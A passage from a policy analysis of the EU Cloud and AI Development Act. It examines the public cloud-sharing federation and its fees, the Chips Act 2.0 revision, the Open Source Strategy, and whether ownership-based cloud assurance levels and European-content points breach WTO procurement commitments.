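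The closest precedent is the €180 million tender for which the Commission wrote its Cloud Sovereignty Framework. The Commission awarded the contracts in April 2026, and they cover six years of purchases by EU institutions and agencies (European Commission, *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement*, 2026). That averages €30 million a year, a tenth of the annual amount implied by the Act's fee forecast, and these buyers already share one set of procurement rules.

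The tender shows that a joint buyer can set demanding conditions and still find suppliers. The European Commission also concluded from it that non-European technology can meet the minimum level of sovereignty if a provider operates it within a strict framework. But the award provides no evidence of lower prices, the main benefit the Commission promises national authorities.

The Commission's own cloud tender also shows how difficult scoring can be. The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system* reports that the Commission had to publish a clarification after questions about how it had applied its framework. That framework had 48 criteria, each with a defined scoring method. Article 32 would give far less experienced buyers four broad criteria and no scoring method. A common scoring guide, which the Commission could base on its tender, would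 make the points fairer to bidders and easier to defend in court.

### Who could share a public cloud

Public bodies also own servers that stand idle much of the time. The EuroCloud Federation would let them offer this capacity to each other through a Commission-run platform that lists available services. If a Danish agency had spare servers at night, a Portuguese university hospital could use them for research computing instead of renting more capacity from a commercial provider. Membership would be voluntary and open to EU institutions and public sector bodies.

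Under Article 35, a member could share only services it provides on hardware it owns, directly or through a company it controls. A ministry could not pass on capacity it rents from Amazon or OVHcloud. It could probably keep its own servers in a rented building, because the ownership rule covers the hardware and not the data centre.

If a company owns the servers, recital 71 adds three conditions. The public body must have decisive influence over the company's main decisions, the company must have no direct private shareholders, and more than 80% of its activities must consist of tasks the public body has given it. These limits are meant to stop a private firm from gaining an advantage over its competitors through the federation, and they help justify exempting the sharing from procurement law.

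The requirements for decisive influence and an 80% share of work may exclude some useful members. If 40 towns jointly own an IT company, no single town has decisive influence over it or accounts for 80% of its work. EU procurement law accepts joint control in similar cases, and the Act could do the same.

A member could charge others only for the additional costs of sharing, which according to the preamble are costs such as isolating the shared servers and managing access, so the price would not help pay for the servers themselves. This keeps the federation from becoming a state-owned competitor to commercial clouds. It also gives the owner little reason to take part, since it would do extra work and accept some security risk without earning anything. Letting owners recover a share of their hardware costs would encourage them to join, but it would weaken the argument that the exchange is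 not a commercial contract.

The Act is also unclear about whether shared services would need an assurance level. Article 30 applies to authorities that "procure" cloud services, and the preamble does not treat sharing within the federation as procurement. A hospital might therefore be able to keep sensitive records on another public body's unaudited servers. The Commission could set security requirements for sharing in implementing acts, but requiring the same assurance level as for purchased services would be safer.

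### How many members the federation would need

Members would finance the federation through a yearly fee. The European Commission expects to charge about €75,000 at first and around €30,000 once all the expected members have joined. It doesn't state how many members it expects, but dividing its revenue forecast by the fee gives the number.

| Year | Share of expected members | Fee revenue | Fee per member | Implied members |
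|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 40% | €2.94 million | €75,000 | 39 |
| 2030 | 60% | €4.41 million | €75,000 | 59 |
| 2031 | 80% | €5.88 million | €75,000 | 78 |
| 2032–2034 | 100% | €2.57 million a year | about €26,000 | 98 |

The forecast therefore assumes 98 members, fewer than four per Member State. The fee would then fall to about €26,000, slightly below the announced €30,000. It would fall suddenly in 2032, not gradually as the text suggests, so an authority would save money by waiting to join. If many waited, the first members would have to pay more of the cost.

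The fee would suit large public bodies better than small ones. The European Commission assumes that a mid-sized virtual machine costs €0.23 an hour on the market and €0.16 in the federation. At a saving of €0.07 an hour, a member would need to run about 120 such machines all year to recover €75,000, or about 40 to recover €26,000. A national agency could easily run that many, but a small town would probably be better off buying through a larger authority.

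The impact assessment also assumes a much larger federation, with 300 authorities. It expects the Commission to spend €123 million on the federation over the assessment period, but fees to bring in only €21 million by 2034. The Commission says its current budget already covers the major costs. But Article 36 would require members to finance the Commission's costs jointly and repay any advances from the EU budget within three years. Authorities would need to know which arrangement applied to the platform before they joined.

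The Commission's estimate of €12.5 billion in savings is even harder to accept. It includes almost €1 billion that the federation's members would save in 2027, well before the Act could apply. About 70% of the 2027 amount consists of payments to the bodies that share their servers, and Article 35 would limit those payments to the costs of sharing.

The calculation starts from 1 GW of public data centres, which the Commission says could run 50 million virtual machines. At the Commission's market price of €0.23 an hour, these would be worth about €100 billion a year, far more than Europe's entire cloud market of €61 billion. The Commission then assumes that other members would use about 1% of this capacity, which would be worth about €1 billion a year. But Europe has 14.8 GW of data centres, so its cloud market works out at roughly €4 billion per gigawatt, and 1% of one gigawatt would be worth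 €40 million a year. The real value is probably higher because many data centres do other work, but that share would have to be very large for the value to reach €1 billion. The federation's estimated costs are about €340 million over the same period, so it might still pay for itself, but only narrowly.

Public bodies nevertheless support the federation because it would make better use of idle resources, according to the European Commission's summary of the impact assessment. They also favour coordinated purchasing. Non-European providers have stressed that they want public procurement to stay open to them. The federation would not bar them from tenders, but no commercial provider, European or American, could sell capacity for workloads that moved to public bodies' spare servers.

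## The Chips Act revision and the Open Source Strategy

The Cloud and AI Development Act would give credit for European processors in public tenders and strategic data centre projects, but few such processors exist. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) proposes a separate regulation to increase the supply. The Open Source Strategy has a similar aim for software, but most of it is not legally binding.

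### What the 2023 Chips Act achieved

The first Chips Act took effect in September 2023, after chip shortages during the pandemic had halted production at car factories. The EU wanted 20% of world chip production by value by 2030, about twice its share at the time. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, judged the Act very unlikely to be enough to meet that target. It cited the Commission's own forecast that Europe's share would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to only 11.7% in 2030.

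The Commission's evaluation is more favourable but reaches a similar conclusion. The first Chips Act brought in over €52 billion of public and private investment in factories and created five pilot lines, where companies test new manufacturing processes before mass production. Yet the Commission accepts that "sovereignty has not yet materially improved", partly because companies cancelled or delayed major projects. The largest was Intel's planned €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, which the company cancelled in July 2025. The Commission says investors had announced about €80 billion in total, so roughly a third of that money has not yet been invested.

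The 20% target is also getting harder to reach because the world market is growing. World chip revenue was $701 billion in 2025, and the Commission cites a forecast of $1.6 trillion for 2030. If Europe's share is now 10%, its revenue would have to grow by 35% a year, from about $70 billion to $320 billion, to reach 20% by then. Even to keep its present share, its revenue would have to more than double.

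The Commission's current estimate of "less than 10%" counts only companies with headquarters in the EU. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, is building a factory in Dresden with three European partners and owns 70% of the venture. The factory will make chip supplies more secure but may hardly change the Commission's figure.

### Support for factories and chip design

Chips Act 2.0 would let companies apply for the status of "European semiconductor technology initiative". To qualify, a project would have to be the first of its kind in the EU, for example by using a manufacturing process that nobody there uses yet. The 2023 act offers a similar status to chip factories. The new one would also cover makers of circuit boards, materials and manufacturing equipment, as well as the stage of chip design that prepares a chip for production.

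The status would make state aid easier to justify and give the company preferential access to pilot lines, but it would not bring money by itself. Authorities would have 12 months to decide on permits. The Commission estimates that permits and design take 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing countries, which adds about €625 million to the cost of a €20 billion factory.

The Chips Act revision has better permit rules than the Cloud and AI Development Act has for data centres. One application would cover everything, including the grid connection permit. The authority would have 45 days to confirm that the application is complete or ask for what is missing, and could make only one further request. The Cloud and AI Development Act has no such deadline, but Parliament and Council could add the same one.

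The Commission would also designate strategic projects that involve several Member States and reduce the EU's dependence on others. The top priority is an "open foundry", a factory that makes advanced chips for any customer. It would produce AI and other chips at 3 nanometres and below (smaller numbers mean newer manufacturing processes). Pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033. TSMC started mass production at 3 nanometres in late 2022, so the European factory would start well behind. It could still be valuable as insurance, but customers would need a reason to choose it over a more experienced supplier.

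Only "domestic" companies could obtain either status, but the term includes companies from countries that have a free trade agreement or a chip partnership with the EU, or that have signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have signed that agreement, and China has not. Intel could therefore count as domestic under Chips Act 2.0, while an American-owned cloud provider could not get beyond assurance level 2 under the Cloud and AI Development Act. The difference is defensible, because a foreign government can't read a ministry's files through a chip factory. But it can still stop a factory by withholding technology or parts, and the definition does not address that risk.

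The definition may also admit companies that the Commission wants to keep out. An EU-based company qualifies if a "Union undertaking" owns and controls it, and any company established under a Member State's law is a Union undertaking. A Chinese group could try to qualify by putting a Dutch holding company between itself and its factory. Recital 72 calls for authorities to consider indirect control too, but the article itself should require this.

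### Measures to create demand

The 2023 Chips Act focused on supply. The evaluation found that European demand was spread across many industries that placed small orders, so new factories could end up underused. *Chips Act 2.0 Puts Demand at Center of Europe's Semiconductor Strategy* (Brans, 2026) describes a clear shift towards customers, chip design and growing companies.

Some of the new measures do little more than arrange meetings. A "demand forum" would let chipmakers present their products to possible buyers, and "demand accelerators" would bring the two together early enough to design chips jointly. This could help a carmaker that needs a specialized chip in modest numbers, but it would not persuade a cloud company to stop using Nvidia's processors.

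Public purchasing could have more effect. Under Article 30, public bodies and utilities buying equipment for critical sectors could ask bidders to declare where their chips come from, how many of the suppliers are domestic and whether there is a second source. Buyers could then set requirements based on the answers, as long as those requirements are "ancillary and non-decisive". Buyers could initially choose whether to ask for the declaration, but the Commission could make it compulsory for particular equipment if risks persisted.

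Buyers could ignore such an obligation if it would lead to disproportionate costs, and they could presume that a cost difference above 25% is disproportionate. The Act has a similar exception for cloud services but sets no threshold, and adding one would make that exception much harder to abuse.

Article 32 goes furthest. It would let the Commission declare a sector "risk-prone" and, if companies did not follow its recommendations, oblige them to keep stocks of chips or buy from more than one supplier. Recital 79 lists carmaking, data centres and industrial automation as especially exposed. Parliament could not block the use of this power. It might achieve little for AI chips, because a data centre operator could buy from both Nvidia and AMD, and both would probably count as domestic.

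### Monitoring the supply chain

The EU knows too little about where its chips come from to anticipate shortages. The Commission would map the industry, develop early warning indicators and pay for a platform on which companies pool supply data. Each company would see only its own data and anonymous totals.

Membership would be voluntary for most companies. They would have an incentive to join because the Commission could demand information from non-members as soon as it saw a risk of serious disruption, before any formal crisis. It estimates that answering would take a large company up to ten working days and cost about €2,800. A company that deliberately gave false information could be fined up to €300,000. A chipmaker with yearly sales of €3.65 billion takes in that much in about 43 minutes, so the fine might not deter a company with something to hide.

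### Emergency powers over chipmakers' orders

The strongest powers would apply only in a formal crisis. A serious disruption would have to cause significant shortages that stop critical sectors from getting or repairing essential products. The Commission would propose the crisis stage and the Council would decide by qualified majority, for up to 12 months at a time. These conditions are the same as in the 2023 act.

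The Commission could then demand production data from any company in the supply chain, buy chips on behalf of Member States and issue "priority-rated orders". Such an order would oblige a factory to serve a particular customer first, at a fair price, even if the factory had to break other contracts. The law would protect the factory from claims for damages. For instance, if a maker of hospital scanners ran out of power chips, the Commission could put it ahead of a games console manufacturer.

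Three groups could receive these orders: projects with one of the two special statuses, companies that accepted the possibility in return for public money, and companies already under a similar order from a foreign government. The Commission could not insist if a factory was unable to make the product or would suffer unreasonable hardship. A company that refused without good reason could pay up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day. A chipmaker with annual sales of €3.65 billion would pay at most €150,000 a day, which may be less than it would lose by disappointing its largest customer.

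The Nexperia dispute shows that these powers might do little in practice. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese factories, and European carmakers soon warned of stoppages. Nexperia makes many of its chips in Germany, but most of them go to China for packaging, the step that turns a bare chip into a usable part. An order to the German factory would therefore have produced more unpackaged chips. Carmakers might not have qualified for help anyway, because recital 102 limits the critical sectors to a list that includes energy, health, transport services and defence but not car manufacturing. Support for packaging plants in Europe would protect better against a similar disruption than the power to rearrange orders.

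The powers would be weakest for AI. Cloud providers and data centres are on the list of critical sectors, but no European factory can make advanced AI chips, so the Commission could not order one to produce them.

### Little money so far

The European Commission estimates that Europe's chip industry needs an additional €120 billion. Its proposal specifies operating money only for the data platform, about €70 million. Funding for the open foundry and other strategic projects would have to come from the EU's next long-term budget, governments and private investors. Brans notes that the proposal leaves the biggest funding questions to the budget negotiations.

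The first Chips Act had the same weakness. The auditors found that the Commission controlled only about 5% of the €86 billion the act was supposed to mobilise, so it had little influence over where the rest went. The act's fund for start-ups ran out of money after two years. Private investors are still reluctant to finance European chip companies that need large sums, and many of these companies move abroad or sell to foreign buyers. Without a budget, the new proposal can speed up factories that others have decided to build, but it can't replace the lost investment when a company like Intel withdraws.

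The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the impact assessment for this proposal too, in January 2026. It approved a revised version in March with reservations, including that the Commission had not sufficiently analysed the risk of inefficient spending.

### How much of an AI data centre could be European

Chips Act 2.0 would require the Commission to coordinate the proposal's "grand challenges", such as developing more efficient AI chips, with those in the Cloud and AI Development Act. One of the latter calls for AI servers with chips designed and made in the EU. The Commission hopes that new data centres will create demand for European chips, but European suppliers currently offer mainly the non-computing parts of an AI data centre.

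| Equipment | What European companies offer | Where the dependence lies |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | A few young designers, such as Axelera AI in the Netherlands | American designs, which TSMC mostly makes in Taiwan |
| Fast memory for accelerators | No large producer | South Korean and American companies |
| General processors | SiPearl's designs from France | Intel and AMD dominate; TSMC makes SiPearl's chips in Taiwan |
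| Servers | Assembly, for example by Bull in France | Most of the chips inside |
| Network equipment | Switches and optical equipment from Nokia | Nvidia's links between accelerators, American switch chips |
| Power supply and cooling | Schneider Electric, Siemens, power chips from Infineon | Comparatively little |

As a rough illustration, suppose chips and memory make up 60% of a data centre's equipment cost, networks 15%, server assembly 10%, and power and cooling 15%. If European companies supplied all the power, cooling and assembly and a third of the network equipment, they would receive 30% of the equipment spending. The operator could truthfully advertise a 30% European share, even though it could not have built the data centre without American and Asian chips.

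The Act's wording makes this problem worse because it gives credit for chips "designed or made" in the EU. A SiPearl processor made in Taiwan would qualify, although it depends on foreign manufacturing. So would an American chip made in Dresden, which depends on foreign design. Buyers would learn more from separate scores for design and manufacturing.

Timing is also a problem, because the Commission wants to triple data centre capacity by the early 2030s, when the open foundry would at best be running a pilot line, so most of the new data centres would buy imported chips. Replacement orders offer a better opportunity, since operators renew AI hardware every few years. European designers could also start with chips for running AI models, which are easier to develop than chips for training them.

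Europe's strongest position is further up the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so TSMC and Intel both depend on it. The Commission calls such a position "indispensability" and wants more of it. It gives Europe something to bargain with if another country threatens to cut off chips, although withholding the machines would hurt ASML and the European companies that need those chips.

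### The chip industry's response and the next steps

In a 2025 Commission consultation, companies and researchers complained about high building and operating costs, slow permits, a shortage of skilled workers and weak demand from AI companies. The proposal deals most directly with permits. It also offers training and support for demand, but would not lower energy prices or create a large European AI company that buys chips.

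*Chips Act 2.0* (2026), by the chips and electronics industry association AENEAS, presents the proposal as building on the first act's achievements. This is true of the pilot lines but much less true of the production target.

As with the Act, Parliament and Council must agree on the text, according to the European Parliament's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026). The Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional governments, also gives a non-binding opinion. EPP-CoR, the committee's centre-right group, gave 2–3 December 2026 as the indicative date for adopting that opinion. The budget talks will probably matter more to chipmakers than the agreement on the text or the committee's opinion.

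### What the Open Source Strategy would do

Most of the Open Source Strategy concerns software, but the Commission also wants to fund chip designs based on RISC-V, an open standard for the basic commands a processor executes. European designers can use RISC-V without paying a licence fee to a foreign company.

The European Commission cites an estimate that the EU spends €264 billion a year on IT products and services, mostly on proprietary ones from the United States. With proprietary software, only the owner may change the code. The strategy tries to build up alternatives in four ways:

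- **Use.** A shared catalogue called the Open Internet Stack would help organisations find European open source products. The target is 30 million active users of open source office, messaging and email tools by 2030.
- **Maintenance.** A new funding instrument would pay for the upkeep of essential components. The EU would also keep copies of critical code and be able to "fork" a project, which means continuing it independently if its owners changed course.
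- **Organisation.** The Commission would help to set up European foundations to look after important projects, starting with the software for the EU's digital identity wallet.
- **Purchasing.** Guidelines would help public bodies write tenders that open source companies can win. Many tenders now describe the features of one proprietary product or demand a turnover that small companies don't have.

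The Commission also wants to use more open source software itself. It already runs an open source messaging service and office suite, and it plans to have staff test laptops with alternative operating systems. Its example may persuade other administrations more than another set of guidelines would, because they could see how well the software works in practice.

Maintenance is the most valuable part of the strategy. Governments like to fund new software, but fixing old code attracts little attention, and volunteers do much of it. The Commission concedes that the €800 million it has allocated to open source under the current EU budget was not focused on keeping projects maintained.

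The new plans would need an estimated €2 billion or so from public and private sources over seven years, and nobody has committed the full amount. That is less than €300 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of the €264 billion. A small sum can have a large effect, since a few developers often maintain a program that thousands of companies use.

### "Open source first" in Articles 41 to 44

The strategy binds nobody outside the Commission. The legal provisions on open source are in Articles 41 to 44 of the Act. Article 41 would only require measures "to encourage" the use of open source, so the many summaries that describe these provisions as an "open source first" mandate are wrong. The strategy does argue that an "open source first principle" could change how public bodies buy software.

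If a ministry chose Microsoft's office software without looking at any alternative, an open source supplier would have no case under Article 41, although it could challenge the decision in court under a real priority rule. Encouraging ministries in general doesn't oblige any of them to do anything in particular, and a government could probably comply by publishing guidance.

France has tried this approach. Since 2016, French law has told public administrations to "encourage" the use of free software and open formats when they develop, buy or use IT systems, but the Health Data Hub still chose Microsoft's cloud in 2019. Italy has a stricter rule, under which a public body may buy a proprietary licence only after a comparison shows that open source or existing public software would not meet its needs. Italian authorities therefore have to give a reason for buying proprietary software, but they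 still use plenty of it, so a strict rule also depends on enforcement.

Parliament and Council could add a similar duty to Article 41. A public body could still buy proprietary software but would have to record why it had rejected the open source options. This would take a few hours per tender, and competitors could challenge the reasons given. The duty would be excessive for small purchases, so a minimum contract value would make sense.

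The remaining provisions would set up a common catalogue of open source software for public bodies, connected to the EU's existing catalogue, and a network of open source programme offices. These offices are small teams that help the rest of an administration choose, use and publish open source software. The Commission suggests that they should also advise on tenders.

Sharing software could save a lot of money. If 20 towns each commissioned a program for building permits at €500,000, they would spend €10 million. If one town published its program and the other 19 adapted it for €50,000 each, they would spend €1.45 million in total. But somebody has to fix errors and update the program when the law changes. If that costs €100,000 a year and the first town pays all of it, that town would have been better off not sharing its code. If all 20 towns split the cost, each would pay €5,000 a year.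 The catalogue would help towns find the program, but they would still need to agree on who pays to maintain it.

### What open source solves and what it leaves open

Open source reduces lock-in because customers can change supplier without changing software. When Broadcom bought VMware and raised its prices, customers could pay the higher prices or move to a different product. If the software had been open source, they could have hired another company to run and maintain the same code. Customers who never switch also benefit, because their supplier knows they could.

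An open source email program on Amazon's cloud is as exposed to American law as a proprietary one, because open source licensing does not determine who runs the servers. Using open source would therefore not be enough on its own to earn a service a higher assurance level, though it would make some criteria easier to meet, such as access to source code for auditors.

Open code also does not guarantee that Europeans control a project. American and Chinese technology companies provide much of the money and work behind the big foundations, and the European Commission notes that companies outside Europe often capture the economic value. As evidence of Europe's contribution, it cites two German companies, SUSE and Linutronix, that supplied 3.8% and 2.0% of the changes in a 2025 version of Linux, the operating system on most servers, though the American company Intel has owned Linutronix since 2022.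 The right to copy the code protects users against a hostile owner only if enough European developers understand the code well enough to continue the project.

Attackers can also use AI to search public code for flaws. Defenders can do the same, so security depends on who finds a flaw first and whether anyone has time to repair it. This is another reason to fund maintenance.

Schleswig-Holstein, the German state that replaced Microsoft's email system, shows the gains and limits of switching to open source software. In December 2025 its digital ministry reported that it was saving more than €15 million a year in licence fees and planned to spend €9 million on the remaining changes in 2026. Outside the tax administration, almost 80% of workplaces had moved to LibreOffice, an open source office suite. The rest still needed Microsoft's programs because specialist applications depended on them.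 Staff complained about problems with the new email system. The state could rely on Dataport, a public IT company it co-owns with other German states, to host the new systems. A town without such a partner would have to find a commercial host and might save much less.

### How open source organisations responded

The organisations agree that the strategy is a step forward but disagree about how much it is worth without binding rules. The Eclipse Foundation's *Europe Chooses Open Source* calls it a landmark because it puts open source at the centre of EU technology policy for the first time. The foundation is based in Brussels and hosts projects that companies develop together, including software for cars, so it is the kind of organisation the Commission wants to strengthen.

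The French free software association April is much less satisfied. In *Despite its good intentions, the European Commission is missing the opportunity* (2026), it accepts most of the Commission's analysis of the obstacles but accuses the Commission of refusing to conclude that free software and open formats need genuine legal priority in the public sector. April's reading of the law is correct, and France's experience with a duty to "encourage" their use supports it.

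FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) takes a position between the two. The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for users' rights to control their software, thinks the strategy could mark a "paradigm shift" if it leads to binding rules, long-term funding and a real role for civil society. The FSFE asks governments to publish taxpayer-funded software, under the slogan "Public Money? Public Code!" The Commission says this principle will guide its own work. The FSFE's demand is narrower than April's, because a ministry could publish every program it commissions and still buy all its office software from Microsoft.

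Parliament and Council could therefore adopt the two ideas separately. A duty to publish newly commissioned code, with exceptions for security, would be fairly cheap and would fill the shared catalogue. A priority for open source in purchasing would affect far more spending and meet more resistance from existing suppliers. It would also require more companies that can host and support the software, so funding for maintenance and small suppliers would matter most there.

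## The charge of discrimination against foreign providers

Most of the stakeholders who consider the Act discriminatory come from outside the EU, according to EPRS. Their case consists of four claims:

- The Act would exclude cloud providers because of who owns them, however secure their services are.
- It would break the EU's trade commitments.
- It would fragment the EU market and raise costs.
- It would provoke retaliation.

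A provider could be wrong about trade law and still be right about costs, so each claim needs its own test.

### Who objects

On the day the Commission presented the Act, CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon and Google, objected in Peters' *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) to excluding trusted providers because of their headquarters and corporate structure. It asked for "verifiable technical security criteria" instead. It expects governments to discriminate in 27 different ways, and fears that Article 31 could extend the restrictions to banks and energy companies. In June the association wanted Parliament and Council to abandon the proposal. The title of CCIA's October position paper, *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work* (2026), suggests that it now hopes to change the Act.

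The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a similar case. In *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Gamble*, Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026) argue that the Commission confuses a customer's control over its systems with the location of the supplier's headquarters. They call the result industrial policy for national champions and predict higher prices, slower innovation and weaker European industry. They also want the EU to consult industry from the outset. The Commission held a roundtable with the American Chamber of Commerce before writing the proposal, but its memorandum does not mention the US government among the foreign governments it consulted.

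On 23 November 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable about the US CLOUD Act. The cable mentions France's SecNumCloud certificate, the EU's Act and debates in Malaysia, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *反擊數位主權限制 美國務卿下令外交官捍衛雲端法案* (2026) that Rubio argues foreign governments are using the law as a pretext for discriminatory policies.

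British industry's criticism is much milder. The trade association techUK shares many of the Act's objectives and does not call it discriminatory. In Wired-Gov's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package* (2026), it mainly asks the British government to work towards recognition as a trusted partner, because British providers could otherwise face new barriers. This is a sensible priority for Britain, which might qualify, but American companies have less reason to rely on recognition.

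### Whether ownership is a security question

The technical criteria that CCIA prefers would not, on their own, address the Commission's concern about foreign law, because cybersecurity certification does not assess how an American parent company would respond to a court order.

The United States replies that such orders are rare and well controlled. The cable points out that the Department of Justice oversees requests for data abroad and that companies can challenge them in court, and it contrasts this with China's rules. That contrast is fair, but the CLOUD Act's own procedure for challenging an order protects only the laws of a "qualifying foreign government", meaning one that has signed an agreement with Washington under the Act. Britain has such an agreement but the EU does not, so a provider with European customers would have to rely on a judge's general willingness to consider foreign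 law.

The EU also claims a power much like the one it objects to in the American law. Under its e-evidence rules, which began to apply in August 2026, a prosecutor in one Member State can order a provider that offers services in the EU to hand over data, wherever it is stored. This weakens any suggestion that the American law is uniquely aggressive, but the law is still a concern for a European ministry, which has good reason to worry more about a foreign prosecutor than about one from its own country.

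The objection is strongest against levels 3 and 4. In some cases, whether a company passes level 3 would depend on who owns it rather than on the risk it poses. An American-owned company would fail even if it proved that it could not obey an order from Washington, while a European company with customers in New York might pass without such proof.

### What the procurement agreement promises

The main trade commitment at issue is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA), which binds only the WTO members that have joined it, including the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and Switzerland. It requires "transparent and nondiscriminatory rules" for the purchases it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *WTO Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA)* (2024). The trade blog Djaghe reports that the United States and Britain reaffirmed their commitments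 under the agreement in May 2025.

Three of its rules matter here. A government must treat suppliers from other parties no worse than its own. It must not treat a locally established company worse because of its "degree of foreign affiliation or ownership". CCIA's *EUCS and Trade Rules* (2023) cited this clause against the ownership rules in the EU's abandoned draft for cloud certificates. A government also must not impose, or even take into account, "offsets", conditions that encourage local development, such as the use of domestic content.

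Levels 3 and 4 would exclude an Irish company because an American company controls it. The ownership clause prohibits this, so the EU would need to show either that its commitments do not cover the exclusion or that an exception permits it.

CCIA's 2023 paper also relies on the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which covers services more broadly. GATS would add little to the charge where public bodies are the buyers, because it largely exempts government procurement. It would matter more if the Commission used Article 31 to make private banks and power companies change providers.

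### Whether the commitments cover cloud services

The GPA applies only to what each party has listed. The EU's list includes "computer and related services". This category predates the modern cloud, but it includes data processing and time-sharing, which means renting time on someone else's computer. WTO judges have interpreted old service categories to include new ways of delivering the same service, so cloud computing is probably covered. The contract must also exceed a minimum value, currently about €140,000 for central governments and €216,000 for regional and local ones.

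The EU could argue that it never promised American companies access to its public cloud contracts. It opens a service to another party's suppliers only as far as that party has opened the same service itself. US federal purchasing rules place "teleprocessing and timesharing" outside the agreement, and federal agencies long recorded cloud computing under the code for those services. The US could answer that the exclusion in its list under the agreement concerns telecommunications, and that a code in a contract database doesn't determine what a treaty means.

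Such details decided the only dispute under the WTO's procurement agreement to have ended in a panel ruling. The United States challenged contracts for South Korea's Incheon airport and lost in 2000 because the panel found that Korea had never listed the bodies that awarded them.

Britain and Japan have less of this problem because both have listed computer services. British-owned companies established in the EU have a second argument, because the EU promised them equal treatment in the post-Brexit trade agreement, even in purchases that the GPA does not cover. Britain and Japan, which have complained least, may therefore have the best legal case.

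### What a public-order defence must show

Recital 64 of the European Commission's proposal relies on Article III:2(a) of the GPA, which allows measures "necessary to protect public morals, order or safety". No panel has interpreted this exception in the procurement agreement, but similar wording in the WTO's agreements on goods and services has produced many rulings. A panel would probably follow them and ask the EU to show three things:

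1. The measure is designed to protect public order.
2. It is necessary. The judges weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade. They then consider whether a less restrictive alternative, which the complaining country normally has to propose, would protect the public equally well.
3. The EU would not apply it as arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries in the same position, or as a disguised restriction on trade.

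Governments often fail on the last point. In a 2005 case brought by Antigua and Barbuda, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that American bans on online gambling were necessary to protect public morals and order. The United States still lost, because one of its laws appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. Brazil lost a similar argument in 2007. It had banned imports of retreaded tyres to protect health, since waste tyres attract mosquitoes, but exempted its neighbours in the Mercosur trade bloc for reasons unrelated to health.

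The Commission's own documents would make the defence harder. Recital 49 counts economic security risks as public-order concerns, and recital 50 lists "monopoly pricing" among the dangers of dependence. High prices are a problem for competition policy, and few judges would call them a threat to public order. A complaining country would also quote the Commission's goal of doubling European providers' market share. A measure can serve two purposes, but this goal makes the security purpose look more like a pretext.

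### Applying the test to levels 1 and 2

Level 1 would discriminate least but has the weakest defence. It would require providers to be established in the EU, which would shut out a company selling from Seattle or Tokyo. The Commission would be using a public-order exception to justify this, but under its own procedure, level 1 is meant for activities that a government has found not to matter to public order.

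The Commission argues in recital 64 that a common minimum makes the whole public sector less vulnerable. That may justify rules on reporting software flaws or on where data are stored, but it hardly explains why the supplier of a library catalogue needs a company in the EU. Parliament and the Council could let small foreign providers appoint a legal representative in the EU instead, as EU data protection law does. The hyperscalers already have EU subsidiaries, so they would gain little from suing over this requirement.

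At level 2, foreign-controlled providers would face extra tests, such as proof that they can prevent foreign access and disruption. This is unequal treatment by ownership, but it is easier to defend because the tests are based on risk and let each company show that the risk does not apply to it. Two things could undermine this defence. First, if auditors read "prevent" so strictly that no American-owned company could pass, the test would become a ban. Second, European companies with business in the United States would face a lighter test even though American courts may have jurisdiction over them too, which resembles the exception for horse racing. Applying the same test to every provider exposed to foreign law, whoever owns it, would remove this second problem but place some extra burden on companies like OVHcloud.

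### Applying it to levels 3 and 4

The obvious alternative to the level 3 ownership rule is level 2. If a provider can prove at level 2 that no foreign government can reach the data, a complaining country would ask what further protection the ownership rule provides.

The EU has a reasonable answer to the charge for some systems. A parent company under pressure could undo its subsidiary's safeguards. WTO rulings let each government choose how much risk to accept, so the EU could decide to accept almost none for a police database. It could cite the case of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor and the American order in June that led Anthropic to switch off two AI models worldwide. It could also show that the restriction is limited, since the Commission expects levels 3 and 4 to cover about 10% of public uses and recital 52 reserves them for "specific cases".

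This defence depends on the national risk assessments. A government that documented why its border control system needs level 3 would be in a strong position. If a government assigned level 3 to its entire administration, a complaining country could easily challenge that decision, and the EU would have to defend it in Geneva.

The option of opening level 3 to associated countries makes the rule less restrictive, but it also creates the problem Brazil faced. If the Commission recognised Japan and refused South Korea, it would have to show that the two countries differ in risk and not merely in diplomatic relations. CCIA objects that no major technology-producing country meets the conditions, "including the European Union itself". On a literal reading this is a fair point, since Dutch export controls stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. But the conditions are meant to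 measure threats to Europe from abroad, so it is not absurd that the EU would fail them. It is a more serious problem if no country can meet the conditions, because then the option does not make the rule less restrictive.

Level 4 has no exception for associated countries. For military systems, the EU could use another clause of the GPA, which lets a government take action it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests in purchases indispensable for national security or defence. This clause gives governments far more discretion than the public-order exception does. Recital 64 does not mention it, and adding it for defence and intelligence would strengthen the Act, though it would not help a civilian ministry that wanted level 4 for its tax records.

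### Points for European content

The points for European content are the part of the Act most likely to breach the GPA. Under the GPA's ban on offsets, a buyer may not "take account of" domestic content in a covered purchase, but Article 32 would require buyers to do so. The Commission stresses that the points would be few and not decisive, but the ban has no exception for small preferences.

The public-order exception is of little help to the EU because Recital 67 justifies the points by aims of industrial policy, namely the strength of the EU's supply chain and the location of innovation. A ministry would also have to apply the points to contracts with no connection to public order. The EU could not rely as easily on the American exclusion for time-sharing either, because building a custom AI system is software development, which is a different service.

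The GPA doesn't cover contracts below its minimum values or contracts for research and development services, which the EU has not listed. If Parliament and Council limited the points to those contracts, they would avoid most of the legal risk, but the points would influence much less spending.

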